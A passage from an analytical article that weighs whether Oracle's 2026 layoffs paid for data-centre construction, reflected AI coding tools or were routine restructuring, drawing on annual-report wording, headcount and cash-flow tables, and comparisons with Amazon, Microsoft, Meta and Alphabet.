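Oracle made a smaller change to the same risk factor. In 2025 it warned that restructurings could "temporarily" reduce productivity while employees adjusted. In 2026 it still warned of lower productivity, but removed "temporarily" and the reference to employees adjusting. The lawyers may only have been tidying the text, but the warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that software had fully taken over the work.

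Note 7, on restructuring costs, changed more. Oracle had described its 2022 and 2024 plans as improving efficiency "due to our acquisitions and certain other operational activities". Its description of the 2026 plan leaves out acquisitions and gives the aims as "certain strategic measures" and greater efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". Oracle does not name those functions or explain "strategic measures", a phrase broad enough to cover moving money into data centres.

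The view that the job cuts helped fund data centres fits best with a passage in management's discussion, where executives explain the year's results. Oracle wrote that most of the restructuring plan's initiatives supported its emphasis on cloud products. It added that some of the savings "were offset by investments in resources and geographies" better suited to those products, including investments in its cloud infrastructure.

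The passage is evidence that Oracle puts some of its savings back into its cloud business, as it did before the largest part of the building programme. It doesn't show a new trade-off between pay and data centres in fiscal 2026, because Oracle had published the same two sentences a year earlier about the 2024 plan, with only the plan's name different. The phrase "resources and geographies" also suggests staff and locations more than chips.

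| Passage | Fiscal 2025 report | Fiscal 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | List of causes without AI | Same list, plus a sentence on AI |
| Note 7 | Efficiency, linked to acquisitions | Strategic measures and efficiency, partly through AI |
| Management's discussion | Mostly for cloud products, with some savings reinvested | Same wording, new plan name |

Oracle comes closer to describing a trade-off in a different risk factor of the 2026 report, where it warns that data-centre commitments could "require us to reduce, delay or reprioritize other investments". The warning is about what might happen and does not mention jobs, but it shows that Oracle's management recognises that data-centre spending competes with other uses of money.

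### Why the accounts cannot trace a saved salary

Oracle's accounts do not link the salaries it no longer pays to any particular purchase. The company pays employees, landlords, lenders and chip suppliers from the same pool of cash. Its 2026 report lists employees, data-centre leases and power, taxes and interest as its main uses of operating cash.

Better bookkeeping would not help, as a hypothetical company shows. It takes in $100 million from customers, borrows $50 million, and spends $60 million on wages, $80 million on servers and $10 million on dividends. The next year it cuts wages to $55 million and borrowing to $45 million, and everything else stays the same.

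| Millions of dollars | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---:|---:|
| From customers | 100 | 100 |
| Borrowed | 50 | 45 |
| Wages | 60 | 55 |
| Servers | 80 | 80 |
| Dividends | 10 | 10 |

If lenders were willing to provide another $50 million, the company would have bought the same servers without the job cuts, and the saving only reduced its debt. If lenders would go no higher than $45 million, the company would have had to give up $5 million of servers or dividends without the cuts, and the saving may well have paid for servers. The accounts are identical in both cases because they don't record what the company would have done otherwise.

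In early 2026 Oracle could raise money fairly easily. It had already signed the contracts it was building for, and investors wanted more of its February bonds and preferred shares than it was selling. Its dividend payments also rose by $1.0 billion in fiscal 2026, so a critic could just as well say that the job cuts were paying for the dividend as for data centres. By November, when Oracle had to offer interest of 7% or more, borrowing had become harder, and each dollar saved on pay was more likely to affect what it could build.

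The most useful indirect evidence would be an internal budget that based a target for job cuts on the cost of the data centres or on what Oracle needed to protect its credit rating. The bondholders' lawsuit could bring such documents to light, although it concerns OpenAI. Without them, the timing of the cuts can show whether they came when Oracle needed money, and their distribution can show whether they fell where AI tools were in use or where older products were in decline.

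### Which jobs disappeared

Oracle publishes an approximate count of employees by function each year:

| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14 |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19 |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8 |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10 |
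| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8 |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33 |
| Total | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 | −13 |

Oracle rounds these figures to the nearest thousand, so the percentages for the two smallest groups are unreliable. Developers and sales staff made up half of the workforce in 2025 but accounted for 62% of the net fall in headcount. Headcount fell by 16% in the United States and by 12% elsewhere, so Oracle was not simply moving American jobs to cheaper countries.

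Headcount fell in every function, including those whose business was growing. A company-wide savings target would explain this, but so would several separate reasons at once.

### Replacement by AI tools

Oracle's clearest public statement on AI and its own staff came in its results of 10 March, before that month's layoffs. Oracle (2026) told investors that AI models for writing code had become so efficient that it had been reorganising its product development teams into smaller groups. It said these teams could build more software in less time, at lower cost and with fewer people. Research and development lost more people than any other function, which is consistent with this account.

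However, the statement covers only software development. Sales and marketing shrank by a larger percentage, which code-writing tools do not explain. Oracle may use AI in sales too, but its reference to "certain functions" in Note 7 is too vague to confirm this. In June, Oracle said that its database and applications businesses were benefiting from its early adoption of AI, which could equally mean AI features in its products or tools for its staff.

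Oracle has not published a measure of how much more its developers produce. CRN reported that executives cited more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users) in Oracle's applications, and 2,000 customers that had started using new application projects in one quarter. These totals are hard to interpret without comparable figures from before the tools arrived or the number of people who did the work.

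Oracle's accounts provide a rougher test of whether AI tools took over the work of the people who left. If they did, Oracle's older businesses should have kept going without those people. Revenue per employee rose by 35% in fiscal 2026, from about $354,000 to $478,000, but much of that came from renting out computing power, where new chips bring in revenue with few extra staff. Excluding cloud infrastructure, the rise was 20%. Even that overstates the gain, because it divides the year's revenue by the number of staff at the end of the year, after many of the people who helped earn it had left.

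Revenue outside cloud infrastructure between June and August 2026, after the cuts, was still about 3% higher than a year earlier. But many customers have contracts that last a year or more, so if fewer staff meant worse support or slower product development, Oracle might not lose those customers until their contracts ended.

Consulting and other services give a quicker signal, because Oracle records most of that revenue as it does the work. Services revenue grew by 10% in fiscal 2026 while services staff fell by 8%, and the business's margin rose from 19% to 27%. Revenue growth then slowed to 5% in the summer of 2026, according to Oracle. AI tools may have helped fewer people produce more revenue, but higher prices, busier consultants or more outside contractors would have had the same effect. Part of the rise in margin came from a fall in bad debts.

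Some of the work may also be moving to other companies. Rhos Dyke of Acropolis Advisors, a consultancy that works with Oracle products, told Millward that the September layoffs could send more business to firms like his. Dyke has an interest in saying so. But if customers do hire consultants for help that Oracle's employees used to give, software has not replaced those employees.

AI tools probably reduced Oracle's need for developers, and perhaps for people in some other functions, but the evidence does not show that AI accounts for most of the 21,000 job cuts.

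### Timing and the need for money

The main direct evidence that Oracle cut jobs to help pay for its data centres is a March 2026 Bloomberg report, which Oracle did not confirm. But Bloomberg attributed some of the planned cuts to AI rather than to a shortage of cash.

If a need for cash drove the cuts, the restructuring plan should have grown when the need grew. The dates fit only loosely:

| Period | Spending and financing | Restructuring plan |
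|---|---|---|
| June to September 2025 | Capital spending forecast of $35 billion | Plan begins, up to $1.6 billion |
| December 2025 | Forecast rises to $50 billion | No change |
| February 2026 | Oracle raises $30 billion | No change |
| March 2026 | Forecast unchanged | Up to $2.1 billion, then large layoffs |
| June to August 2026 | New forecast of up to $95 billion, a lower S&P rating and $20 billion of share sales | No change |
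| September 2026 | Record operating cash flow | Up to $2.8 billion, then more layoffs |

The December figures fit poorly with the explanation that Oracle cut jobs to help fund its data centres. That month, Oracle raised its spending forecast by $15 billion but left its restructuring estimate unchanged. It raised that estimate only in March, a few weeks after selling $30 billion of bonds and preferred shares. Oracle also said that most of its latest large AI contracts would not require it to raise more money. A company desperate for cash would probably have acted sooner, and would have had less reason to keep raising its dividend payments.

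However, large layoffs take months to plan, so a decision made after the December forecast could easily have appeared in the accounts in March. Oracle also knew that heavy spending was coming when it started the restructuring plan, because its contracted revenue had more than tripled that summer.

The September layoffs can be used to argue for or against the view that Oracle cut jobs to pay for data centres. Business Standard reported them alongside rising data-centre spending, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected. Oracle had just reported record operating cash flow and completed its share sale, so it was not about to run out of cash. But almost half of that cash flow came from customer prepayments, and free cash flow was still negative.

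Oracle's need for profit may explain the timing of the cuts better than its need for cash. New data centres reduce profit by adding depreciation, rent and power bills. The cloud and software business's margin fell from 63% to 59% in fiscal 2026, mainly because of infrastructure costs, yet Oracle has been promising investors higher earnings per share. In September, management said lower operating costs had offset the cost of opening data centres, which is the closest Oracle's executives have come to publicly linking the job cuts to the data centres.

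Lenders also compare debt with earnings. Selling shares raises cash but not operating earnings, whereas a smaller pay bill raises operating earnings every year. The data centres could therefore have given Oracle a reason to cut jobs even when it had plenty of cash. This version of the funding explanation assumes that Oracle would have accepted higher staff costs if the data centres had not been putting pressure on its profits, which is plausible but unproven. It does not assume that Oracle spent the saved pay on data centres.

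### Ordinary reorganisation

Oracle cuts jobs regularly. It started restructuring plans in fiscal 2022, 2024 and 2026, and recorded $716 million of costs under the 2022 plan and $746 million under the 2024 plan. Some cuts would very likely have happened in fiscal 2026 even without the data-centre spending or AI tools.

If those two earlier plans are typical, a routine reorganisation costs about $730 million. That is around a third of the $2.1 billion that Oracle estimated for the 2026 plan in May 2026, and about a quarter of its later estimate of $2.8 billion. Assuming the cost per job stayed similar, routine reorganisation therefore leaves most of the 2026 plan unexplained.

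Changes in management gave Oracle reason for a larger reorganisation than usual. In September 2025 it replaced its chief executive, Safra Catz, with Clayton Magouyrk from cloud infrastructure and Mike Sicilia from industry software. Mark Hura took charge of worldwide sales the same month. New managers often reorganise what they inherit, and Oracle lists management changes first among its reasons for restructuring. The plan began before these appointments, but Oracle enlarged it twice under the new leaders.

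Shifting demand could also help to explain why sales and marketing shrank so much. Sales of software licences fell by 9% in fiscal 2026, to $4.7 billion, after rising by 2% the year before. Oracle may need fewer salespeople for licences, and its very large AI contracts come from a handful of customers. But falling licence sales cannot explain cuts across the whole company, because licences bring in only 7% of its revenue and cloud applications, which also need a sales force, grew by 11%.

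The explanations overlap at Oracle Health, formerly Cerner. Millward found former Cerner employees among those who lost their jobs in September. Oracle more likely cut these jobs because it is replacing Cerner's products than because the acquisition had created duplicate roles. Oracle's risk factor still lists acquisitions among its reasons for adjusting the workforce, but it bought Cerner in 2022, and Note 7 does not give acquisitions as a reason for the 2026 plan. Days before the layoffs, Oracle announced an entirely new medical-records system built from AI agents, which could leave less work for people who maintain the old one. Oracle also says that AI agents make its health-care software easier to install, so the cuts could reflect the change of product, automation or both.

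Hale reported in September that Oracle was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles, which suggests that it was changing the mix of skills in its workforce as well as cutting staff costs. Oracle wrote in its annual report that experts in AI computing had become increasingly difficult to hire. Existing employees filled 20% of its open positions above entry level in fiscal 2026, down from 29% a year earlier, so Oracle may have been looking outside the company for skills that its own staff lacked.

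A simple shortage of money does not easily explain this hiring. The hiring fits a broader funding explanation, in which Oracle moved its budget, for staff as well as equipment, from older products to data centres. The reorganisation and the building programme are parts of the same strategy. Without the data centres, Oracle would not have turned towards cloud infrastructure, and it might have kept many of its older teams.

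### Whether companies credit AI for other cuts

Critics suspect that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice often called AI washing. A company that says it has become more efficient looks better to investors than one that says it hired too many people or needs to save money.

There is some evidence for the suspicion. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a survey of businesses in the bank's region. Only 1% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, although about 40% used it. In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing faster. It suspected that some firms were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news by attributing them to AI.

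This evidence is of little use for judging any one company, and AI coding tools improved rapidly during 2026, so a survey from the summer of 2025 is a poor guide to whether Oracle needed fewer programmers the following spring. It is still a reason to ask for figures when a company attributes job cuts to AI, and Oracle has not supplied any.

Oracle had an incentive to emphasise AI. Investors feared that AI would let new companies write business software cheaply and take customers from established sellers. On the March earnings call, according to CRN, Sicilia said that AI coding tools "would be a threat if we weren't adopting them", but that Oracle was adopting them very rapidly. Smaller development teams were evidence for that claim. AI was also a more reassuring explanation for the cuts than a shortage of cash, at a time when Oracle was asking investors for up to $50 billion.

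Открытые системы quoted dismissal notices in which the reason given for the cuts did not mention AI or data centres. Employers have good legal reasons to keep dismissal letters vague, so this omission does not show that Oracle misled investors.

The main argument against this suspicion is that Oracle repeated the claim about AI in its annual report. Senior executives must certify the report, and investors can sue over material falsehoods in it. American law gives some protection to forecasts, such as the statement that AI "may continue" to reduce the workforce, but not to the statement that it already has. In 2024 the SEC also fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI.

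Oracle is unlikely to have invented the effect of AI, because it could be held liable for a false statement, but this is little evidence of how large the effect was. The sentence in the risk factor would be true even if AI tools had removed only a few hundred jobs. Oracle's lawyers also had a reason to include even a small effect, because American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as merely possible when it had already happened.

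The law is also less strict about what a company leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Oracle could therefore have had the cost of its data centres in mind when it planned the layoffs without having to say so, and the absence of that reason from its annual report is only weak evidence against the view that the layoffs were meant to help fund the data centres.

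## Staff cuts and data-centre spending at other large technology companies

Other companies have also cut jobs while building data centres, so their records can help test whether companies make such cuts to pay for construction. If a shortage of cash drives the cuts, companies whose capital expenditure exceeds their operating cash flow should cut more deeply than those that can build from earnings. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are the natural comparisons. Each spends more on construction than Oracle does and has far less debt relative to its earnings.

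### Five companies side by side

Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Alphabet's was better over the year but was worsening, and had been negative for two quarters running (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta's turned negative at about the same time, falling from $784 million in the second quarter (Meta, 2026) to minus $2.1 billion in the third (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*).

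| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Spending as share of operating cash flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oracle, year to May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 | 174% |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |
| Meta, April to September 2026 | 64.7 | 66.0 | −1.3 | 102% |
| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 | 89% |
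| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 136.2 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 47% |

Microsoft's row covers an earlier period than the others, the year leading up to its large layoffs of 2025. Its capital expenditure then rose to $115.9 billion in the year to June 2026, still less than its net profit of $133.7 billion.

The job figures are harder to line up, because some are net changes in headcount and others are announced dismissals:

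| | Job cuts or change in headcount |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Headcount down 13% in the year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | 14,000 office jobs cut in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026 |
| Meta | Headcount down 1% in the year to June 2026, with most of a further 8,000 due to leave by September |
| Alphabet | Headcount up 5% in the year to March 2026 |
| Microsoft | About 15,000 jobs cut in May and July 2025, after a year in which headcount did not change |

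Amazon's 30,000 job cuts fell on its roughly 350,000 office staff and amount to almost 9% of that group. They are only 2% of its total workforce of about 1.5 million, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery. The office figure is the better comparison with Oracle, which has no parcel warehouses.

At first sight, the figures seem to support the funding reading. Oracle, Amazon and Meta spent more than their operations produced, and they made the deepest cuts. Microsoft and Alphabet could cover their spending over the periods in the table. Microsoft cut about 7% of its staff, while Alphabet's workforce grew by almost 9,000 in a year to 194,668 (Alphabet, 2026).

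### Meta cut as deeply as Oracle with a much smaller shortfall

The size of the shortfall matches less closely. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026) and 75,472 in June. The June figure still included about 8,000 people who had lost their jobs in May. Once they have all gone, Meta will have about 67,500 employees if it hires no one else, 14% fewer than at the end of 2025.

That is about the same as Oracle's 13% reduction. But while Oracle's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by 74% over its financial year, Meta's exceeded its own by only 2% over the six months in the table. Meta also held $81.6 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2025, enough to cover a gap of that size for many years without dismissing anyone.

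A legal settlement may have contributed to Meta's small free cash flow shortfall. Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health. If it paid at least a quarter of that in cash before the end of September, its free cash flow would have been positive without the settlement.

Meta's long-term debt grew from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although its cash flow had not yet turned negative. Its managers were evidently preparing for higher spending and may have planned the job cuts for the same reason.

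### Cash before the cuts

A company decides on layoffs before it carries them out, so its cash position beforehand is more relevant than its position a year later:

| Job cuts | Period beforehand | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---:|
| Microsoft, May and July 2025 | Year to June 2025 | $71.6 billion |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Year to September 2025 | $14.8 billion |
| Oracle, March 2026 | June 2025 to February 2026 | −$21.9 billion |
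| Meta, May 2026 | Calendar year 2025 | $43.6 billion |

Of the four companies, only Oracle was running a deficit. The other three had money left over after paying for their data centres, so they had no existing shortage that could have forced them to cut staff. This seriously weakens the simplest version of the claim that the companies cut staff to fund data centres.

However, managers plan ahead, and Amazon's free cash flow was falling quickly. In the results that covered the October cuts, Amazon (2025) reported that capital expenditure had risen by $50.9 billion in a year while operating cash flow had risen by only $18.0 billion, which implies that free cash flow fell from about $47.7 billion to $14.8 billion. Anyone at Amazon who projected the same decline for another year would have expected a deficit, and a large one followed.

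Meta's managers could also have forecast a deficit. The company now expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025 and well above the $115.8 billion in cash that its operations produced that year. The idea that companies cut staff to help fund data centres therefore fits Oracle, Amazon and Meta if the cuts were a response to expected deficits.

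Microsoft did not need to cut staff to pay for its data centres. It had more than $70 billion to spare when it cut 15,000 jobs, and its profit still exceeded its capital expenditure a year later. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the last quarter of that year alone (Microsoft, 2026). It may have made the cuts to protect its profit margin or to move people into AI work.

Alphabet was still hiring in March, even though it had been doubling its capital expenditure for several quarters. Rijo's figures imply that it plans to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, more than its operations produced in the latest twelve months. It covered the third-quarter gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, and it stopped buying back stock. The increase in headcount came before the two quarters of negative cash flow, so Alphabet may yet cut jobs.

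Alphabet's choice shows why a deficit alone is a poor measure of financial need. In August, Alphabet could borrow at about half Oracle's interest rate or less. Amazon's deficit was larger than Oracle's in dollars, but its operations produced five times as much cash. A company that lenders trust can run a deficit for years and keep its staff. Oracle had less room to do so because one credit-rating agency placed it one step above junk. It is therefore more plausible that staff cuts helped pay for data centres at Oracle than at any of the other four companies.

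### How far the savings would go

The cuts at these companies would pay for even less of the building than Oracle's. Suppose each job cost $300,000 a year, well above Oracle's average of $182,000 without stock pay:

| | Jobs cut | Yearly saving | Capital expenditure | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 30,000 | $9.0 billion | $210.7 billion | 4% |
| Microsoft | 15,000 | $4.5 billion | $115.9 billion | 4% |
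| Meta | 8,000 | $2.4 billion | $140 billion (middle of forecast) | 2% |

The corresponding estimate for Oracle is 7%. Meta would have to save more than $1 million per job for its cuts to cover 6% of its planned spending.

Severance also offsets part of the first year's saving. On its October 2025 earnings call, Amazon (2025) estimated its severance at $1.8 billion, almost the same as Oracle's charge for all of fiscal 2026. That is about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 job cuts announced that month. However, the charge was for "planned role eliminations", and if it also covered the 16,000 people notified in January, the average would be $60,000.

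Savings of this size can do more to raise profit than to pay for construction. Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% a year earlier, or from about 12% excluding severance and a $2.5 billion legal settlement. A saving of $9 billion a year is $2.25 billion a quarter, or 1.1% of Amazon's quarterly sales. The job cuts could therefore account for about half of the increase from 12%, but they would have covered only a fifth of the cash deficit.

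Meta had more reason to worry about profit. Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 20% in the third quarter, down from 40%. The settlement caused most of the fall, but even without it the margin would have dropped to 35% because other costs grew faster than revenue. As at Oracle, pressure on profit explains the staff cuts at least as well as a shortage of cash does.

### What executives gave as the reason

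In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's office workforce over the next few years. When the first large cuts came in October, he gave the clearest denial, telling investors that the cuts were not really about money or, for the time being, about AI. According to The Register's *Amazon cash juggernaut keeps rolling despite recent bad news*, he attributed them to a company culture that had drifted after many acquisitions.

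His denial is somewhat credible, because Amazon had positive free cash flow at the time and blaming AI would have suited a company that sells it. But outsiders can hardly check whether "culture" was the cause, and no chief executive wants investors to think that a spending plan forced him to dismiss people. Jassy was also speaking only about the October cuts. Amazon has since raised its capital spending plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cash flow has turned sharply negative.

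Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to staff in July 2025, a few weeks after the second round of layoffs. He said the company was thriving and cited its record capital spending as one sign of success. He acknowledged that the layoffs seemed at odds with this and presented them as part of the constant change the industry demands. The memo, much like Oracle's annual report, covers heavy investment and job cuts without presenting either as the reason for the other.

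These explanations concern two companies that began cutting staff before cash became tight. They are evidence that large technology companies cut staff for reasons unrelated to a deficit, so it is harder to infer Oracle's motive from its deficit alone, but they can't show why Oracle's managers made their cuts.

### Limits of a five-company comparison

Five companies are too few to establish a pattern. There are ten ways to choose three companies from five, so even if layoffs were unrelated to cash, there would be a one in ten chance that the three companies with deficits also made the three deepest cuts. The ranking also depends on how cuts are measured. Amazon falls from third to fourth if its warehouse staff are included, and Microsoft shows no cut if the measure is the change in headcount over the year to June 2025.

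The companies also define their spending differently. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in its capital expenditure, whereas Oracle excludes assets acquired under them. Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds of asset sales, and its $220 billion plan covers robots and satellites as well as data centres. Alphabet has been building up stocks of its own AI chips, some of which it sells to customers as complete systems. It put $11.0 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, which reduced its operating cash flow without adding to capital expenditure.

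Differences between the businesses matter more. Advertising brings in 98% of Meta's revenue, so most of its computing power serves its own products, and it has to recover the cost through better advertising or new services. Oracle builds mainly for customers who have already signed contracts, so the same deficit carries different risks at the two companies. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the latest quarter, which makes its deficit easier to defend than it would be at a slower-growing company.

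The companies that spend most on AI are also among the heaviest users of AI tools. If those tools let them manage with fewer programmers, heavy spending and job cuts would occur together even if no manager had moved money from payroll to data centres. Comparing headcount with cash flow cannot separate the two explanations. The New York Fed's survey of businesses covers far more companies, but it cannot separate them either, because it asked about the use of AI and not about spending on data centres. A proper test would need many companies that use AI to a similar extent but build different amounts, and very few companies build on this scale.
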